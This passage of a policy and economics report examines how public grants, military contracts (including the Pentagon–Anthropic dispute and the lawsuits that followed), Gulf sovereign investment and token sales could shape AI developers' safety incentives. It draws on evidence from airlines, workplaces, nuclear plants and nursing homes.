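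A state can also convert one form of funding into another. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised.

### Whose harm a state counts

Public money should suit safety work because a government has reason to care about harm to people outside the developer. If an AI accident shuts down hospitals, the government has to deal with the patients, the lost tax revenue and the angry voters. It also has less reason than a company to keep a useful safety technique secret.

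Evidence from universities suggests that private funding can make research more secretive. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell summarises her joint research on declines in federal research funding at 22 American universities. Affected researchers published less, especially basic research, and were about twice as likely to become inventors on a patent. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved. Howell attributes this partly to a shift towards private funders, whose contracts give them rights to the results. Such contracts might also keep private a safety technique that every developer could use.

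But a government mostly counts harm to its own people. In the earlier hypothetical example, a funder who ignored external harm wanted $120 million spent on safety, and one who counted all of it wanted $360 million. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the harm fell evenly on everyone, a US government that cared only about Americans would want to spend about $154 million, and a British government that cared only about Britons would want to spend about $128 million. Either would want to spend the full $360 million if all the harm fell within its own country.

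Governments also want powerful AI for their armed forces, intelligence agencies and economies. A defence ministry that fears a rival's progress may see a six-month delay as dangerous in itself. Military and intelligence work is often secret, so outsiders can't check how carefully the customer uses a model. Elections can change a programme's aims halfway through. Grant applications also take time. Applying for one of the small energy grants that Howell studied could occupy one or two employees for two months, which is hard for a start-up with only enough money to last four months.

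### What small grants did for energy companies

Howell's energy research gives unusually good evidence on how public money affects young companies. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme funds companies with fewer than 500 employees, and the government takes no shares in return. In 2013, a company could win up to $150,000 from the Department of Energy for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million, paid over two years.

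The winners were probably better companies to begin with, so Howell used a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants that only just won with those that only just lost. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, typically about 11, without knowing how many would get money. A separate office then set the cut-off. If it funded two companies, the second- and third-ranked applicants were probably about equally promising, but only the second got a grant. If such pairs consistently differed after the award, the grant was probably the cause.

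*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that the first grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The paper attributes this mainly to the prototypes the money funded, rather than to the government's endorsement. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) found that the grant also increased citation-weighted patents by about 250%, revenue by about 15% and the number of employees by about 19%. The effects were larger for young companies, and each earlier award reduced the effect on patents by about a fifth.

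Howell found no clear effect of the larger second grant on revenue, wages or employment. The grant appeared to double citation-weighted patents, but that result weakened and lost statistical significance when she included companies that had won before. There were too few applicants to compare those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, so even the patent result may partly reflect better companies winning.

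This is partly because of who applied. Almost 40% of the first-round winners never sought the second grant, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules required applicants to keep the same business strategy and be no more than half owned by investors, so many of the companies with the best alternatives left the programme.

A public grant can lead a safety-focused developer to a different kind of funder. If a government gave 100 start-ups $150,000 each, it would spend $15 million, and about nine of the start-ups would raise venture capital that they otherwise would not have. If venture investors then pushed those nine to release products early, the grants would have contributed to that pressure. But without the grants, the nine might have had no safety product at all. To influence the later stages, the government would have to attach lasting conditions to the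 first grant, such as a duty to publish safety results, but strict conditions might drive away the most promising applicants.

How a government asks for proposals also affects the results. Howell and three colleagues compared two kinds of US Air Force competition, one for narrowly specified technologies and one in which companies could propose anything they thought the service would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to see the military adopt its technology, to raise venture capital and to produce original patents, while winning a narrowly specified one had no measurable effect. An agency that specifies the safety research it wants may therefore get less for its money than one that lets researchers suggest ideas, though none of these outcomes measures safety.

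### Public grants for AI safety

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them under human control. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and Amazon cloud credits worth up to £5 million. It also planned for some work to move from grants to venture capital, and offered access to private investors for ideas that could become products.

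The fund started with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 projects. The money is only partly public, since contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the institute runs the fund, which may reduce the companies' influence because a researcher whose work embarrasses one of them doesn't have to ask that company for the next grant.

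The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with a high risk of failure, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Yoshua Bengio became the programme's scientific director in 2024. The programme originally aimed to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and show that they were acceptably safe. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation for the machine learning, and expected that organisation to have strong governance and security. ARIA reportedly abandoned that award in late 2025, as commercial models improved, and put more emphasis on mathematical and software tools. The most advanced AI can easily change during the years it takes to plan a public programme.

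American public funding specifically for AI safety research has been modest. The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, launched with Open Philanthropy in 2023, offered about $20 million. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by improving its performance on ordinary tasks. This condition is sensible for a funder that wants to fund work that companies would not, because companies already have good reason to pay for better performance. The European Union's AI Office has used procurement instead, inviting bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical work on measuring risks from general-purpose AI, to help it enforce the EU's AI Act.

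Most of this research is too recent to judge, and counting projects doesn't show whether they reduce risk. The institute could eventually apply Howell's method to the Alignment Project if it kept its rankings of applicants and followed those on both sides of the cut-off. The sums are also small. The project's £27 million (roughly $36 million) is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

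### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Military contracts can be much larger, and the state wants to use what it buys. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats these facts as undisputed and rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.

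Anthropic had already given the military a less restrictive usage policy than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and could not switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

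In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He accepted that autonomous weapons might eventually be vital to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. On surveillance, he objected to the use itself, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could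 combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, said the military "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, accepting the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the disagreement was largely about who decides how the military uses the technology. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the Pentagon's case well: a military that depends on a supplier faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

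On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

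President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal decision on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

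### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | Federal court in northern California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by any person |
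| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

In March, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction. In August, she found that they were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She thought the continuing contract talks were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

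In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law, and in September it upheld the label. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the military some functions even without a remote switch, because it shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon will keep needing new versions. The judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

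Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she read the law as covering deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a technology industry association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its worry about how the decision affects other suppliers is fair, because under the majority's reading a company that honestly states a limit and keeps to it can count as a security risk.

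The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive as well as the law, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth threatened to impose the label if Anthropic refused the clause, and imposed it when Anthropic refused, which fits the appeals court's account. Judge Lin's account better fits the other measures, because a dispute over one clause does not easily explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

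On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

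### What a military customer did to the restrictions

The Pentagon mostly weakened Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic loosened its usage policy to serve national security customers, and later offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It made these concessions before any threat, so the wish to win and keep a customer may have changed more rules than the ultimatum did. Anthropic kept the two limits that the Pentagon attacked hardest.

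A state customer can also make a developer more careful. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before the military uses it. Few commercial customers could demand that much. But this testing checks whether a model is secure and does what the military wants, not whether the military should use it for a particular purpose.

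Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because the $200 million contract was small. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, it earns that much in little more than a day, though it was much smaller in February. The label was a far bigger threat. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. The Pentagon's power came mainly from its ability to frighten other customers, and it could use that power even against a developer that had never taken public money. A start-up that sold only to the military would have found it much harder to refuse, even without the label.

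Anthropic's listing still succeeded nine months later, so investors evidently did not consider the dispute fatal. But Judge Lin's March injunction had prevented most of the damage, and refusing might have hurt Anthropic much more without it. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

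The effect may be larger on other developers than on Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor and was not neutral. If the Pentagon buys only from companies that accept its clause, this selection will leave military suppliers with fewer restrictions than other developers, even if no supplier has changed its rules. Judge Henderson also feared that the ban would influence how suppliers behave, because Anthropic's replacement would know that refusing a demand could bring the same label.

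The dispute may also discourage developers from asking how the military uses their models, and they would then learn less about how those models fail. Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Money from the Gulf

A foreign state that buys shares in an American company can offer an enormous amount of money, but it cannot label the company a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon. Sovereign wealth funds don't have a venture fund's ten-year deadline, so they could be tolerant of a delayed release. Their governments may also want more than profit, such as data centres on their own territory or access to the best models.

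Anthropic was at first selective about investment from Gulf states. When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought almost $500 million of the shares.

In a July 2025 message to employees, parts of which WIRED published, Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He would have preferred that no AI company take it, but since rivals already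 were, he saw no inconsistency in reluctantly doing the same.

Amodei distinguished between selling shares and giving authoritarian governments control over the technology. He still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, because a government could seize or misuse the computers, whereas a shareholder without special rights cannot order anyone to release a model. OpenAI went further, accepting investment from MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, in 2024 and joining a plan for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

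The distinction between shares and computers is useful, but Amodei saw its weakness. An investor who might join the next round has some influence even without votes, and he thought the largest sums might come with requests for more than shares. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse them if they came. That plan depends on managers refusing even when they most need the money.

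His argument about rivals is harder to accept as a general rule, since every developer can use it to justify whatever the least careful one has already done. It is strongest if Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by staying at the frontier, but if Anthropic doesn't, the money only adds another fast competitor.

Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX co-led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026. Neither fund is widely known to have changed a release date, a safety test or a usage rule. Since its listing, Anthropic has been able to turn down a Gulf fund much more easily than it could in 2025.

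## Token sales

A developer that wants to raise billions of dollars without having a foreign state, a chip maker or a venture fund among its shareholders could try selling tokens to the public. Tokens are digital units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. No leading safety-focused AI developer is publicly known to have funded its work this way, though OpenAI considered it in 2018. Some smaller AI projects have tokens, but most of the evidence about token sales comes from businesses unrelated to AI safety.

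### How a sale works

Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, held one of the first large token sales in the summer of 2014. Buyers paid in bitcoin for a token called ether, which did not exist yet. When the network started a year later, they could sell their ether or use it to pay for running programs on the network. The organisers sold about 60 million ether and created another 12 million for the project's foundation and early contributors, so insiders began with about a sixth of the total. Buyers got no vote at the foundation and no share of its income.

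In later sales, insiders have often kept much more of the tokens, sometimes over half. To reassure buyers, founders usually accept a lock-up, which might prevent them from selling any tokens for a year and then let them sell a few more each month for two or three years. A founder whose first tokens unlock in March has a reason to announce good news in February and delay disclosing a worrying test result until April.

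The money from a token sale often goes to a foundation based in a country such as Switzerland, and the foundation's directors decide how to spend it. Tezos, another blockchain project, raised $232 million in 2017. Within months, its founders were in a public dispute with the president of the Swiss foundation that held the money, and the launch was delayed. The buyers had no vote over the founders or the foundation, and the terms of the sale called their payments non-refundable donations. Some buyers sued, and the case ended in a $25 million settlement.

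### Shares, pre-payments and gifts

| | Claim on profit | Vote | How the buyer or giver can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Usually none | Sometimes on the network's rules, rarely on the developer's decisions | Using the network, or selling the token for more |
| Share | Yes | Usually | Dividends, or selling the share for more |
| Pre-paid service | None | None | Using the service |
| Donation | None | None, unless the donor negotiates one | No financial gain |

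A token that pays for computing is similar to a pre-paid service, except that its value can change. A $100 credit with a cloud company buys $100 of computing, while tokens bought for $100 might later buy $20 or $500 worth. Many people therefore buy tokens only to resell them. In the United States, this can legally make a token sale an offer of securities, which requires much more disclosure. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion for a future token in early 2018, but the US securities regulator sued before Telegram could deliver it. In 2020 Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to the buyers.

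Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute is harder to classify. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin about half of all its tokens without asking him. He gave much of this away that May, including a share to the institute, which valued it at $665.8 million.

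The institute received a donation and did not hold a token sale, since it issued no token and promised nothing to token holders. But it could spend the gift only after selling the tokens, and the buyers were speculating on a joke currency and had no say in AI safety. The institute later helped fund LawZero, so the buyers' money has probably paid for some of a safety laboratory's work. The institute had the same incentives as any charity with a large one-off gift, except that it had a strong reason to sell quickly, because the gift's stated value assumed that the price would hold during the sale.

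### What a token can pay for

In a 2018 theoretical paper, the economists Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans worked out how much a venture can raise by selling tokens. In their model, an entrepreneur sells tokens before building a digital platform and promises to accept only these tokens as payment for using it. Customers then must compete for a limited number of tokens, which gives the tokens value.

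The amount a token sale can raise is limited because the tokens' value depends on customers' demand in a single period, whereas a share entitles its owner to part of the profits of every future year. Suppose a platform will open in a year and then sell $40 million of computing annually, half of it profit, and that investors want a 20% annual return. If customers buy a year's worth of tokens at a time, all the tokens will be worth $40 million at the opening and about $33 million today. All the shares would be worth $100 million today, because $20 million of annual profit is a 20% return on that amount.

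Catalini and Gans also found that an entrepreneur raises the most at the start by promising never to increase the supply of tokens, because early buyers then have more reason to save them. But a developer that unexpectedly needs another year of tests cannot create more tokens to pay for it without breaking the promise, and buyers who expect it to do so will pay less for the initial tokens.

In this model, a token can fund something that customers will pay to use, but not research that nobody buys. A laboratory that studies whether AI models deceive their users would have to attach its token to another product, as Conjecture sold transcription. Speculators may pay more than the model predicts, but a laboratory that depends on them has to keep them interested.

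### Discipline and the developer's own savings

Critics argue that token sales make developers less accountable to their funders and more focused on the short term. A venture fund pays in stages and can refuse the next payment, while a token issuer may receive all the money at the start. Token holders who dislike how the developer spends it can usually only sell. Most tokens carry no claim on profit, so their price depends heavily on attracting new buyers, and a striking demonstration probably attracts more of them than a careful safety report. Founders can also sell their tokens as soon as the lock-up ends, years before a venture fund would normally get its money back.

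Block.one raised about $4.1 billion for a blockchain called EOS in a year-long token sale that ended in June 2018. It later put much of its wealth into a cryptocurrency exchange, and many EOS holders felt it had neglected their network. In 2021 the network's operators voted to stop releasing tokens to the company, but they could not recover the billions it had already raised.

Weak discipline could also help safety. Thousands of small token holders could not easily force an early release by threatening to withhold money, as the investor in Weiss's example does, and a developer that already had $4 billion could ignore such a threat. It would be about as free as a charity with an endowment, so its founders' views would matter even more than usual.

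The freedom a token sale gives a developer depends on how the developer holds its savings. Suppose it spends $1 million a month and holds 24 million of its own tokens, worth $1 each, which gives it 24 months of runway. If the price falls by 80%, the tokens are worth $4.8 million and will last less than five months. The developer must also sell five million tokens a month instead of one million, which may push the price down further. If it had sold half of its tokens for dollars before the fall, it would still have more than 14 months of runway.

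Delaying a release for safety reasons could itself lower the price of a developer's tokens. A developer that spends $1 million a month and holds $24 million in dollars would have 21 months of runway left after a three-month delay. If it held the same sum in its own tokens and their price fell 30% on the news, it would have less than 14. A listed company's share price may drop just as far after such an announcement, but the drop doesn't reduce the cash in its bank account.

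FTX's collapse shows that an 80% fall in a token's price is realistic. FTX's own token, which Alameda held in large amounts, lost more than 80% of its value within days as customers rushed to withdraw their money. Token prices can also rise. Ethereum's foundation estimated that it lost about $9 million by holding bitcoin after its token sale, but its ether later became valuable enough to support it for years without large investors.

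Most tokens do much worse than ether. *Blockchain Lifecycle Prediction* (2026) cites figures from the data company CoinGecko showing that 3.7 million of almost 7 million registered tokens had stopped trading by 2025. Anyone can create a token in minutes, and many of these were jokes or frauds, so the figure exaggerates the risk to a serious developer.

*Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and colleagues, 2020) studies sales closer to the kind a developer might hold. It covers more than 1,500 token sales that raised $12.9 billion in total, an average of less than $9 million each. It counts an issuer as successful if it avoided failure and employed more people over time. Issuers did better when they disclosed more, committed themselves credibly to the project and gave other signs of quality. But good teams may be more willing to do these things, so requiring a weak team to publish a budget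 might not help it succeed.

The study also used an instrumental variable, as Bernstein did for stock-market listings, to estimate how the start of exchange trading in a token affects its issuer. Trading led issuers to employ more people, which counts against the view that immediate trading merely distracts a young company. But an AI developer could use the extra staff to test its models or to release them sooner.

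### AI projects with tokens

Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI work, never held a public sale of its token, TAO. Instead, it has created new tokens and given them to participants since 2021. Within each of its specialised markets, or subnets, 41% of the new tokens go to those who supply the AI work, 41% to those who score it and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner. The network has issued about 3,600 TAO a day since December 2025. If each were worth $300, a year's issue would be worth nearly $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

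Bittensor pays for safety only where a subnet's participants choose to score it. At least one subnet rewards the detection of AI-generated images and video. But since 2025 each subnet has had its own token, and market demand for that token affects how much new TAO the subnet gets. A subnet that does useful but dull work may therefore lose money to one with better publicity.

Gensyn, a London start-up, is building a network on which people can rent out computers for machine learning. Users pay for computing with Gensyn's token, and suppliers deposit tokens that they can lose if they cheat. In December 2025, Gensyn offered 3% of its tokens to the public for at most $30 million. It set aside nearly 30% for investors and 25% for the team. Venture funds had already invested about $50 million, so the token did little to free Gensyn from large investors. Some of Gensyn's research is on proving that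 a distant computer did the training it was paid for, and regulators might one day use similar methods to check what developers train. Customers want that proof too, so commercial pressure should not harm this research much.

Nous Research, an American developer of openly available models, raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. The round reportedly valued Nous's future tokens at $1 billion. Nous trains its Hermes models to follow the user's wishes and refuse less often than most other models. Many safety researchers would call that careless, but people who build decentralised AI often think the greater danger is a few companies controlling the technology. They held that view before they issued any tokens, and it probably explains their choice of funding and their approach to refusals.

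None of the three is a leading safety-focused developer or is known for a formal policy on when it would withhold a dangerous model. Comparing them with Anthropic would therefore show very little about how tokens affect a developer that starts out cautious.

### OpenAI's $10 billion idea

The closest case is an initial coin offering, another name for a token sale, that OpenAI discussed but never held. OpenAI says that Elon Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to an offering that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. That is more than three quarters of what all the sales in Howell and colleagues' sample raised in total. It was also far more than OpenAI could use at the time. In notes from November 2017, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up its work.

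*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that some members of the safety team objected early. On January 21, Sam Altman told Musk in an email that they had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future". He did not describe the effects they feared. He planned to ask the whole staff for their views the next day.

Musk rejected the idea on January 31, predicting "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO". He also wrote that the only paths he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both, so he may have preferred a plan that involved his own company. Brockman replied that evening that Musk's decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking" (OpenAI, 2024). The safety team's objections may have contributed to that change of mind, but the emails don't show how much. The outcome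 of the trial doesn't show this either. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both sides, described the abandoned plan to Musk as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". If the token was meant as a pre-payment for computing, Catalini and Gans's limit suggests that $10 billion was far too ambitious. OpenAI's revenue reached about $13 billion in 2025. Even buyers who had foreseen this in 2018 and wanted a 30% annual return over seven years would have paid only about $2 billion for tokens worth that year's revenue. Speculators might have paid more, but OpenAI could then have faced the same legal trouble as Telegram, when it had already spent much of the money on computers.

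Zilis reported that Altman was now considering investments from four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. The corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla led the first round in 2019. By then, the cap had doubled to 100 times. Microsoft's licence later gave it the kind of access those corporations had wanted.

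## Ownership, financial pressure and safety in other industries

Patents, citations and drug approvals are at best indirect evidence about safety. Airlines, factories, nuclear plants and nursing homes record accidents, injuries and deaths, so researchers can test more directly whether an owner's incentives or a shortage of money makes an organisation more dangerous. The results are mixed, and some profit-seeking owners seem to have made their businesses safer.

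### Airline profits and later accidents

An airline that cuts maintenance or training saves money immediately, while any resulting accident may come years later or never. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents also reduce profits, so she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Her model has the form

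expected accidents = flights × e^(−0.97m + other factors),

where m is the margin. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience, flights abroad, operations in Alaska and the year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

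When Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the estimated effect of profit on safety grew. This counts against the explanation that good managers make an airline both profitable and safe, without profit itself having any effect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a bad financial year can also bring new routes or staff departures that raise the risk even if the airline doesn't cut its safety budget.

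The effect seemed strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, and the six largest showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to be sure the groups really differed. The difference was clearer in reports of less serious incidents, but careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the regulator may have watched them more closely.

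A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to Brigham Young University, where the study was done, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that managers are most tempted by small savings when those savings decide whether they reach a target. If so, a funder's revenue target may harm safety more at a developer that is about to reach it than at one that has clearly missed it.

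### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, asked whether companies short of money have more injuries. They linked US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them, covering 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at a typical workplace were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These effects are larger than existing estimates of how much an inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

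Debt might simply be a sign of bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a much lower tax rate.
- In the 2008 financial crisis, companies whose loans happened to fall due had trouble replacing them.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

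Injuries fell when companies' cash increased and rose when it decreased. The three tests imply that an extra year's cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Each test has problems. Injuries at the affected and unaffected workplaces were already following different trends before the financial crisis, and the oil test relied on 150 workplaces owned by just 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that any one result could have another explanation, but doubt that a single alternative could explain all three.

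Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Such savings can also hurt shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, although poor management could explain part of the difference. A company short of cash may therefore skip even precautions that would eventually save it money.

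Lenders can add to the pressure. When a borrower breaks a condition of its loan, the lender can usually demand early repayment, which gives it strong influence over how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that lenders' pressure to cut costs after a breach makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees. A lender may dislike a gamble that could ruin the borrower but still favour cuts that slightly raise the risk of injury.

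Having more cash does not always make a business safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices they cannot control. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Each hour spent on safety then meant more lost revenue. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of the mine's output. A company can therefore neglect safety because it lacks the money, or because it would lose too much income by stopping work.

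### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American utilities traditionally sold nuclear power at regulated prices that covered their costs. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, the utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at those the utilities kept.

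Safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Together, they also produced over 40 billion more kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because a reactor earned them nothing while it was shut down, whereas a utility with guaranteed prices lost much less from a shutdown.

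Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day, and a worn pump has a 10% chance each year of causing an incident that leads the regulator to close the plant for 100 days. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a $25 million repair pays for itself in two and a half years. An owner who plans to run the plant for another ten years would make the repair, but one who plans to close it in two years would not. If the regulator let the plant keep running after an incident, an owner would have little financial reason to repair the pump.

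Hausman similarly warns that the improvement she found depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that it might not occur at a plant close to permanent closure. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, which owners have too little incentive to prevent because their liability is limited.

The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in this research's data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Emergency shutdowns are also an awkward measure of safety, because a market owner wants fewer of them to protect revenue as well. The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is therefore fairly weak, but neither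 study found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

### Deaths in nursing homes after buyouts

A private equity fund is organised much like a venture fund, but it usually buys whole, established companies. It pays for them largely with loans that the company itself must repay, and typically sells them within three to seven years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied how these buyouts affect patients in US nursing homes. Their data covered 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought between 2004 and 2015, other for-profit homes, and 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

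In a before-and-after comparison with other homes, buyouts were associated with an increase in deaths of only about 2%. But the homes admitted healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, as Bernstein did for listings. They compared each patient's distance from the nearest private-equity home with the distance from the nearest other home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and those who lived closer to a private-equity home were about as old and as ill as the rest.

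Living five miles closer to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of going to one by 2.6 percentage points. By this distance-based estimate, going to such a home raised the patient's risk of dying during the stay or the following 90 days by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average risk. Gupta and colleagues reported the same 11% in the version they published in 2024.

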